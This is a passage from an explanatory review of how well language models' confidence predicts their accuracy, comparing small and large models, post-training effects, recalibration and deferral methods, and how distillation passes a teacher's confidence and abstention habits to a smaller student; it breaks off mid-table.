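Users who can't check an answer often have little besides the model's confidence to judge it by. A small model's lower accuracy would matter less if its confidence were reliably lower when it was wrong, because users could discard those answers or pass the questions to a larger model. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether confidence predicts accuracy less well in small models than in large ones, largely because the studies obtain confidence in different ways and score it with different measures.

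### Where a confidence figure comes from

On a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is a single letter, so the probability it assigns to that letter can serve as its confidence. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the model can word the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" each get part of the probability, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in Paris.

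Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, got around this by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning, usually with another model's help. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. This method doesn't need the model's probabilities, but the model has to answer every question 50 times.

Asking the model to write down a percentage takes much less computation. But the model generates this figure in the same way as any other text, so it may partly imitate how people write such figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one test, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%.

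A model can also evaluate its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a method called P(True), which shows the model a question along with the answer it gave, and asks whether that answer is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The confidence is A's share of the probability:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A) + \pi(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.75.

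### Calibration and ranking

Even a calibrated model can be poor at ranking, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Researchers also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Three invented models show how the measures differ:

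| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 60% | 99% | 95% | 0.37 | 1 | 0.36 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a user who accepted only the answers it gave with 99% confidence would get all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. Model C's confidence is no better than Model A's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is much lower than Model A's only because it is more accurate.

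*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of commercial models, but its results are hard to interpret because accuracy affects the Brier score. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions included spatial puzzles, calculations, requests for a particular word in a famous book, and practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. In every generation, the larger model had the better (lower) Brier score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 0.103, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

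Part of this advantage may come from larger models getting more questions right. But low accuracy can't fully explain Flash-Lite's result. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would never score worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's confidence figures must be poor too. Nearly all of them were either close to 25% or above 80%. The developers haven't published the sizes of these models, so the study can only compare each developer's cheaper models with its more expensive ones.

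### Written confidence stays about the same

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 instruct models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each question, they gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests, so the small models were about as confident as the larger ones.

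Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 50% of the time and the other 85%. Their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.05, although both have an AUROC of 0.5.

The Qwen2.5 models come close to this pattern on ARC-Challenge:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83% | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 88% | 0.492 |
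| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 98% | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92% | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94% | 0.655 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE plus accuracy gives its average confidence. This sum stays between 83% and 98% while accuracy nearly triples. On TruthfulQA, it stays between 84% and 98% while accuracy rises from 22% to 79%. ECE therefore falls with model size mainly because accuracy rises toward average confidence, which changes little.

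Ranking improves with size in the Qwen2.5 models, but even the largest has an AUROC of only 0.655. The Llama models show almost no improvement between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Gemma-3-12B ranks its answers better than the smaller Gemma models on TruthfulQA, but not on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, it is right 89.2% of the time and has a low ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC is 0.509, so its confidence is almost no help in finding its wrong answers.

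Comparing models of equal accuracy shows the effect of size more clearly. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B both answer about 75% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. The smaller model has a higher ECE (0.229 compared with 0.164) because its stated confidence is even higher, but that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better. But the two models come from different developers, so training could account for both differences.

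Larger models also tend to state a nearly fixed level of confidence. When Chhikara gave models SimpleQA questions without answer options, ECE was about 0.80 for the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and 0.45 for GPT-4o. With four options, it fell to 0.36–0.37 for the small models and 0.037 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ECE probably fell mainly because its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, while its average confidence changed little. Adding accuracy and ECE puts that confidence at roughly 80% without options and 77% with them. The sums for the small models are also between 80% and 86%. These estimates are rough because the models declined to answer some of the questions without options.

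Michael and colleagues found a related pattern in 11 models, including several flagships. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is called the hard-easy effect, and psychologists have long observed it in people. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The researchers built a test called LifeEval to control difficulty precisely. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model must guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability for any guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models lowered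 their confidence on harder questions, but not nearly enough.

LifeEval is also useful for comparing model sizes because accuracy varies little between models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48% and the 70-billion-parameter version 54%, out of a possible 57%. The larger model had the worse ECE, 0.185 compared with 0.142, because its stated confidence was 12 points higher but its accuracy was only 5 points higher. This is a single pair of models on an unusual task, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of size can disappear when greater accuracy doesn't lower the ECE.

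### Why studies of size disagree

Kadavath and colleagues had reported a clearer benefit of size. They measured the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large, varied set of tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Accuracy improved too, but they saw no obvious causal connection between the two improvements.

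Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they measured agreement among samples. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and math problems, without answer options. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, which got many more questions wrong.

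Their explanation resembles OpenAI's argument that training should leave base models nearly calibrated. Suppose that for each question in some set, a model gives one answer in 70% of its samples, but these answers are right for only 60% of the questions. Training should already have corrected this by lowering the probability of those answers in all their wordings. To make the correction, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It doesn't need to identify the right answer, so a small model can be calibrated on questions about facts it hasn't learned.

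To test this idea, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers to GSM8k problems. Calibration was better where the add-on could predict the answers well. The researchers proved only parts of their theoretical argument.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different signals. To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to connect each option with its letter, and a small base model may do this poorly even if its open answers are well calibrated. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. One possible explanation is that small models have learned less about the multiple-choice format, so their calibration worsens there first.

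Rai and colleagues' results for Llama-2 models show that the signal, the task and the measure can each change the ranking of model sizes. The researchers fine-tuned the models on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Average confidence from probabilities | ECE from probabilities | Brier score | Average written confidence |
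| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 0.22 | 99.0% |
| Inference, 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 0.19 | 98.7% |
| Inference, 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 0.17 | 89.8% |
| Same meaning, 7B | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 | 0.16 | 99.0% |
| Same meaning, 13B | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 | 0.16 | 98.8% |
| Same meaning, 70B | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 | 0.11 | 93.8% |

The 70-billion-parameter model has the lowest ECE of the three at recognizing questions with the same meaning and the highest at inference. Its advantage in the first task is only about one percentage point, while its disadvantage in the second is about ten. Its probabilities on the inference task are too low, and ECE penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, although underconfidence is safer for many uses.

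The largest model has the best Brier score on both tasks, partly because it is more accurate. Its written confidence also matches its accuracy best. If accuracy stayed the same when the models wrote down a confidence figure, the 7-billion-parameter model was overconfident by about 14 points on the inference task, while the 70-billion-parameter model was within about 1 point of its accuracy. The smallest model is therefore the worst calibrated on this task by written confidence, even though it is the best calibrated by another signal.

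Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, found another case in which a larger model was worse calibrated. They asked two sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3 to predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 49% of the time, with an ECE of 0.165, and the 8-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time, with an ECE of 0.200. The larger model's average confidence was about 8 points higher, more than its gain in accuracy. Both models were less accurate than a simple rule based on each reader's past likes, so this result may only show how models behave on a task they can barely do.

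Ranking depends less on size when models evaluate their own answers. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared GPT-4.1 with four open models on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. With P(True), GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B had these results:

| Test | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, Ministral-3-3B | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, Ministral-3-3B |
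| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Kapikiran and colleagues also tried methods in which the model writes several candidate answers, then compares or judges them. Adding a "none of the above" option and treating its probability as a sign of doubt improved ranking in 11 of 12 comparisons. With the best method for each model and test, ranking varied little across the five models, although accuracy fell steadily as the models got smaller.

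The study supports only a limited claim because it compares models from different families and picks the best of nine methods after seeing the results, which makes every model look better than it would in use. The ranking task also may not be equally hard for small and large models, since small models get more easy questions wrong. A small model might separate topics it knows from topics it doesn't, while a large model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the same difficult topic. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, so a small model with a good AUROC could still be badly overconfident.

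Even so, Ministral-3-3B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of most of the small models Shen tested. Part of the reason may be that written confidence scores produce many ties. If a model writes 90 or 95 after almost every answer, most pairs of right and wrong answers get the same score, and the AUROC stays near 0.5. The probability in P(True) can take any value, so it can reflect small differences in confidence that round numbers hide. Ministral 3 is also newer than Shen's models, and better training may have helped.

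*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well confidence estimates hold up when the wording changes. They held up slightly better in larger models, but the trend was often inconsistent between methods and models. The paper suggests that earlier research found stronger trends because it often considered only particular confidence signals, such as the probability of the answer.

### How post-training changes confidence

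Base models learn to match the probabilities of real text. If the text supports "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, a base model predicts best by giving them those probabilities. If further training then gives the model one point for each right answer, it earns the most points by answering "Canberra" every time. All its samples agree, which looks like 100% confidence, although the answer is right only 70% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, but it still pushes the model toward overconfidence.

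Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to see which stage of post-training worsens calibration. The base model was well calibrated, and a version trained to imitate example responses was mostly well calibrated too. This kind of instruction training uses the same objective as the base model's training, so it still rewards accurate probabilities. The third version, which had also gone through preference training, was much worse calibrated. Preference training raises the probability of responses that judges preferred over others. All three versions have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

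The effect on written confidence is less clear. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer confident responses, in which case training on their preferences would teach models to state higher figures. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey published in 2026, cites research in which the written figures of models trained on human feedback were more reliable than their probabilities. Michael and colleagues also found that written confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. That comparison is somewhat biased against token probabilities because the models had reasoned before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it will give the letter C a very high probability whether or not its reasoning was sound.

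Reasoning improves the confidence that models state but makes another confidence signal worse. On LifeEval, five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although both groups were about equally accurate. A reasoning model can work through the problem before it states its confidence, and on LifeEval it may be able to estimate the probability directly. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 also had a better Brier score with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141), but high effort (0.121) brought no further gain.

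However, agreement among samples became a poor indicator of accuracy when Nakkiran and colleagues had models reason through math problems. A model usually can't predict where its reasoning will lead, so its training can't have corrected the probabilities of the final answers. The base models became underconfident, in that their most common answer was almost always right even when many samples disagreed with it.

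Post-training can also target calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. At both sizes, this training gave a lower ECE than the other methods tested on GPQA and TriviaQA, neither of which was used in training. *CALIBER* also notes that some methods with a low ECE were poor at predicting which answers would be wrong.

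Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among samples and found that small base models, which have had no post-training, were about as well calibrated as large ones. The overconfidence of small chat models is therefore probably not an unavoidable result of their small size.

### Correcting confidence after training

Users can correct a model's confidence without retraining it if they have some questions with known answers. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, $T$. It divides the log-odds of each confidence figure $c$ by $T$:

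$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{c}{1-c}}{T}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With $T = 2$, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the confidence falls to 75%. (This $T$ is separate from the temperature setting that controls how a model picks tokens.)

Temperature scaling can't bring a confidence above 50% down to below 50%, however large $T$ is. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right only 30% of the time, temperature scaling can't reduce its ECE below 0.20. Shen found that this limit matters in practice for small models. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test, the best possible temperature left the ECE close to the limit.

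Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down. A shift of −3 lowers 90% confidence to about 31%. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-3-1B had an ECE of 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

Neither method changes AUROC, because both keep the answers in the same order of confidence. Gemma-3-1B answered 25.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and its AUROC was 0.516. After the correction, its confidence is effectively about 25% for every answer, which matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

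A confidence correction that works for one task may not work for another either. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, where its confidence needed almost no change, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. So a company that corrects a small model's confidence on familiar questions may still get overconfident answers when users ask different ones.

### When a model should defer

A system with a deferral threshold gives a model's answer only if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a larger model. Shen set such a threshold for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA. Platt scaling lowered a written confidence of 100% to 94%, and one of 90% to just under 70%. The threshold was 70.2%, so the system deferred a legal question about domestic violence that the model had answered incorrectly with 90% confidence.

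Shen's procedure is also meant to guarantee that the error rate among the answers the system gives stays below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the model gets 29 test questions right in a row. If its true error rate were 10%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the user can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. But trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so with 20 candidate thresholds, the same guarantee would require 57 right answers in a row.

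Using 200 questions per test to set the thresholds, Shen could guarantee an error rate below 20% in only three of the 22 cases:

| Model and test | Error rate without deferral | Share of questions answered | Error rate with deferral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

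On ARC-Challenge, both models met the error limit because they were already accurate, and deferral hardly changed their error rates. Deferral made a real difference only on TruthfulQA, where the system had to defer more than half of the questions. No model qualified for a limit of 10%. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of about 8% on ARC-Challenge, but 200 questions were too few to prove that its rate was low enough.

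The guarantee also holds only for questions like those used to set the threshold. When Shen applied thresholds set on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, all five models he tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

Better ranking would make deferral more useful for small models. Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right. With perfect ranking, a system could give those 60 answers and pass the other 40 questions to a larger model. With ranking no better than chance, about 24 of the 60 answers it gave would be wrong, and it would pass on about 24 questions the small model had answered correctly. The methods Kapikiran and colleagues tested were better than chance, but much closer to it than to perfect ranking.

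Ranking answers perfectly by confidence would not increase the number a model gets right. The small models in Chhikara's study answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without answer options. Even if their confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, avoiding every false answer would mean leaving about 95% of the questions to a person, a search engine or a larger model.

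## What a small model inherits from a larger teacher

In distillation, a small model is trained to copy the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 chat models this way. The outputs contain the teacher's answers and, depending on the method, may also show how confident the teacher was and which questions it declined. Copying them can make the student more reliable, but the teacher's confidence and its choices about which questions to answer suit a model with more knowledge than the student has.

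### Three ways to distill a model

The classic method matches probabilities. The teacher and the student process the same input $x$, each computes a probability for every option $k$, and training brings the student's probabilities $p_S$ closer to the teacher's $p_T$. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the quantity to minimize as

$$-\log p_S(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_k p_T(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(k \mid x)}{p_S(k \mid x)}$$

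The first term rewards the student for giving the correct answer $y$ a high probability. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In their example, a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and gives 72% to "cat", 20% to "fox", 6% to "dog" and 2% to "rabbit". Training on the label alone would push the student towards 100% for "cat". In a language model the options are tokens, so if the teacher gives "Canberra" 70%, the KL term trains the student to give it 70% too.

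Another method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains to write the same answers by minimizing $-\log P_S(y_T \mid x)$, where $y_T$ is the teacher's answer. Developers can do this even with a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities, but the text hides most of the teacher's uncertainty. If a teacher that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% always writes its most likely answer, the student sees only Canberra and learns to be certain. If the teacher instead samples from its probabilities, 100 answers would show roughly the 70%, but a single answer would not. From single answers to many similar questions, the student can learn how uncertain the teacher is about that kind of question, though not about each one.

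Sampling a teacher repeatedly can show how widely its answers to a question vary. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to predict this variation. On the trivia test TriviaQA, students that predicted it more accurately were better at detecting hallucinations.

In the third method, known as on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it, computing its own probabilities at each token. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, which the teacher's text may never contain. This method often uses the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models:

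$$\sum_k p_S(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_S(k \mid x)}{p_T(k \mid x)}$$

Both versions are zero for a perfect copy, so the choice matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly, as a small student often can't. Suppose the teacher gives two answers 49% each and a third answer 2%:

| Student's probabilities | KL divergence | Reverse KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too certain: 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
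| Too spread out: 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Compared with forward KL divergence, reverse KL penalizes a small student more for giving probability to answers the teacher treats as very unlikely, and less for favoring one answer when the teacher is split between two. This can keep the student from writing nonsense, but it can also make it overconfident.

On-policy distillation can also be slow to correct tokens that the student is already sure of. The usual version works from one sampled token at a time and corrects that token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the student gives it. For the same disagreement with the teacher, a token at 99% gets a fiftieth of the correction that a token at 50% gets. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, argue that these updates can be weak even when the teacher has more to teach. Their method compares the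 two models' probabilities for the token directly, which restores much of the correction.

### Why calibration may not transfer

A student can give the same answers as its teacher with quite different confidence. If the teacher gives Canberra a 60% probability of being Australia's capital and the student gives it 95%, both answer Canberra and are marked correct. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, uses a large teacher and a small student to illustrate this problem, and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration.

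Copying the teacher's confidence exactly can also be a mistake, because it is too high for a student that is right less often. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that carry out tasks over many steps. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high wherever the teacher could succeed and the student can't. The student's mistakes also lead it into situations the teacher rarely encountered, so the mismatch can grow with each step. The paper describes the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as largely untested.

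Some teachers are badly calibrated. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) compared two sources of training signal on multiple-choice algebra questions: the teacher's own answer probabilities and a probe, which is a small network trained to predict the answer from the teacher's internal vectors.

| Training signal | Confidence of the signal | Accuracy of the signal | Student's confidence | Student's accuracy |
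| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's probabilities | 74.5% | 44.7% | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The student that learned from the overconfident teacher was overconfident by 21 points, and the one that learned from the probe was overconfident by 6. The teacher's vectors apparently contained better information about its uncertainty than its probabilities did. Neither student was good at the task, on which guessing among five options would get 20% right.

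Calibrating the teacher first may help, although the clearest evidence comes from image models. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two kinds of image classifier with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. Temperature scaling of the teacher, which doesn't change its accuracy, raised students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1 point in six teacher-student pairs of similar design. This supports the argument, reviewed by Fang and colleagues, that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the truth, which isn't always the most accurate one.

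Those experiments measured the students' accuracy, but *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) looked at calibration, again in image models. Students of well-calibrated teachers were also well calibrated. A student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher, probably because its training used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. So calibration can pass from teacher to student when the student sees the teacher's full probabilities. A language model that writes out its confidence learns it as text, so these results may not apply there.

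### Teaching a student its own success rate

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how on-policy distillation affects the confidence a model states in its answers. The teacher is the same model as the student, but it also sees extra information, such as a correct solution, which gives it good reason to be almost certain. The student learns to state the same high confidence without having that evidence. A small student of a larger teacher is in a similar position if the extra information is facts that only the teacher has stored.

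Their remedy is to replace the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. During training, the student answers each question several times and a program checks the answers. If six of eight are right, the student learns to write 75%. It still learns its reasoning from the teacher. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when the teacher saw worked demonstrations:

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Average written confidence | Gap in points | ECE |
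| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 0.587 |
| Science questions | Standard distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 0.486 |
| Science questions | With own success rate | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 | 0.266 |
| Use of software tools | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 | 0.324 |
| Use of software tools | Standard distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 | 0.321 |
| Use of software tools | With own success rate | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 | 0.228 |

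The new targets greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy. They also worked for Olmo-3-7B, whose ECE on the science questions was 0.429 after standard distillation and 0.176 when the target was its own success rate.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, standard distillation raised confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them shrank in all eight combinations of model, test and distillation method. They also claim that this kind of distillation makes overconfidence worse, which these results don't support. However, standard distillation sometimes made confidence less informative. When Qwen3-8B used tools, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because the model wrote nearly the same confidence figure every time. When the model was trained to state its own success rate instead, this chance rose to 56%.

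The pattern was similar across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Standard distillation pushed average confidence close to 100% at every size, so a larger model could only be better calibrated by being more accurate. When the models learned their own success rates, their confidence rose with their accuracy. The method needs training questions whose answers a program can check, and about eight attempts at each, but it requires no extra computation once the model is in use.

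For long answers, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes using a stronger teacher because smaller models often struggle to estimate reliability. The student notes how reliable each part of its reasoning is, then commits only to what it considers reliable, and the teacher scores the whole text. A possible weakness is that the teacher may endorse a claim because it has stored the fact itself, even if the student was guessing.

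### Better answers without the teacher's reasoning

A user could judge a distilled student's reliability by its teacher's if distillation produced a small copy of the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested how closely students match their teachers. They distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and evaluated them on 19 tasks in math, commonsense reasoning and instruction following. They compared the students with models of the same size that they had fine-tuned on the same data without a teacher.

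| Student | Gain in math | Gain in commonsense reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The smallest students gained the most, partly because the larger ones were already good at these tasks. Ramesh and colleagues also measured fidelity, the similarity between the student's written reasoning and the teacher's. Distillation raised fidelity compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but students whose reasoning was closer to the teacher's were not more accurate. On GSM8k, the correlation between fidelity and accuracy was 0.01. Students that matched the teacher's final answers more often weren't more accurate either, and on the arithmetic tests MultiArith and SVAMP they did worse.

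The main fidelity score, BLEU, counts shared words and phrases, so a student that made the same argument in different words would score low. This is less of a concern because a second measure, based on meaning, ranked the students almost identically. But neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so the result doesn't show that the students reasoned badly.

Random noise in the teacher's scores lowered the students' accuracy, and heavy noise cut the math accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter student from 56% to 6%. A teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task lowered a student's performance by up to 40%. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned more from the 7-billion-parameter model than from the 14-billion-parameter one, so the largest teacher wasn't always the best.

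Students may copy a teacher's mistakes more readily than its right answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) compares distilled students with models trained without the teacher's information. It covers over 4,000 models, mostly for images and audio, but including two very small language models. Where distillation clearly made students more like the teacher, it often raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers more than agreement with its right ones.

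Part of this asymmetry may arise because agreement has more room to grow on questions the teacher gets wrong. If a separately trained model already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the questions the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, distillation can add at most 5 points of agreement on the first group but up to 60 on the second. The student still copies mistakes from its teacher, which makes it a poor check on them. The same experiments weaken the case that students learn much from their teachers. Accuracy often improved the most when the researchers replaced the teacher with one that gave every option the same probability. This suggests some of the benefit comes from discouraging overconfidence in the training labels.

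### How a student learns to hallucinate

A teacher model answers when it has stored the relevant fact and may abstain when it hasn't. A smaller student can store fewer facts, so if it copies these decisions, it will answer questions that it can't answer correctly.

For example, suppose a teacher knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 40. The student has stored 25 of those 60 answers and none of the others. If it copies the teacher's decisions, it answers 60 questions and gets 35 wrong, assuming that its guesses fail:

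| Student's behavior | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the teacher's decisions | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Answers everything | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Abstains whenever it lacks the fact | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The teacher never guessed, but its student guessed on 35 (47%) of the 75 questions it couldn't answer. The student still did much better than one that never learned to abstain, so whether distillation increases or reduces hallucination depends on how the student would have behaved without it.

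Copying the teacher's decisions about when to abstain should cause less trouble when the right decision is the same for both models. For example, both should abstain when a programming package doesn't exist or when a supplied document doesn't contain the answer. The student still has to recognize these cases, but it doesn't have to account for differences between its stored facts and the teacher's.

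*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study of models that imitated ChatGPT, is consistent with this account. It found that imitation improved the style of open models and how well they followed instructions, but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Paid raters had trouble telling the imitation models from ChatGPT. A confident tone apparently transferred much more easily than the knowledge behind it. This doesn't prove that imitation caused the false answers, because the models may have made similar errors before.

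Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the cause more directly. They fine-tuned models on factual questions and varied the share of training examples whose answers the model didn't already know. Models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what they already knew. As they learned the unfamiliar answers, their hallucinations on other questions increased linearly. The 35 questions in the example above are of this kind, because the teacher's text contains answers that the student doesn't know. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, but training on a teacher's text has the same objective.

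*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two other findings that help explain the effect. In one, learning a new fact made a model more likely to give that fact's answer even in unrelated contexts, so a model that had just learned a name might produce it where it didn't belong. In the other, models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in their training, so they answered confidently if those examples had confident answers.

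The second finding also suggests a remedy. A developer can ask the student each question and replace the teacher's answer with "I don't know" wherever the student fails. This would teach the student to abstain according to its own knowledge. In the example, the 35 wrong answers would become abstentions if the student can tell those questions apart from the 25 it knows. However, the student would also lose the chance to learn some of the 35 facts.

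### When the facts are in the prompt

Distillation has a better record in a task that requires little stored knowledge. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on general instructions, with and without a larger teacher's probabilities, and then had them summarize news articles. Another model scored how well each summary agreed with its article. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest weight on the teacher:

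| Student | Teacher | Longer summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | One-sentence summaries (BBC) |
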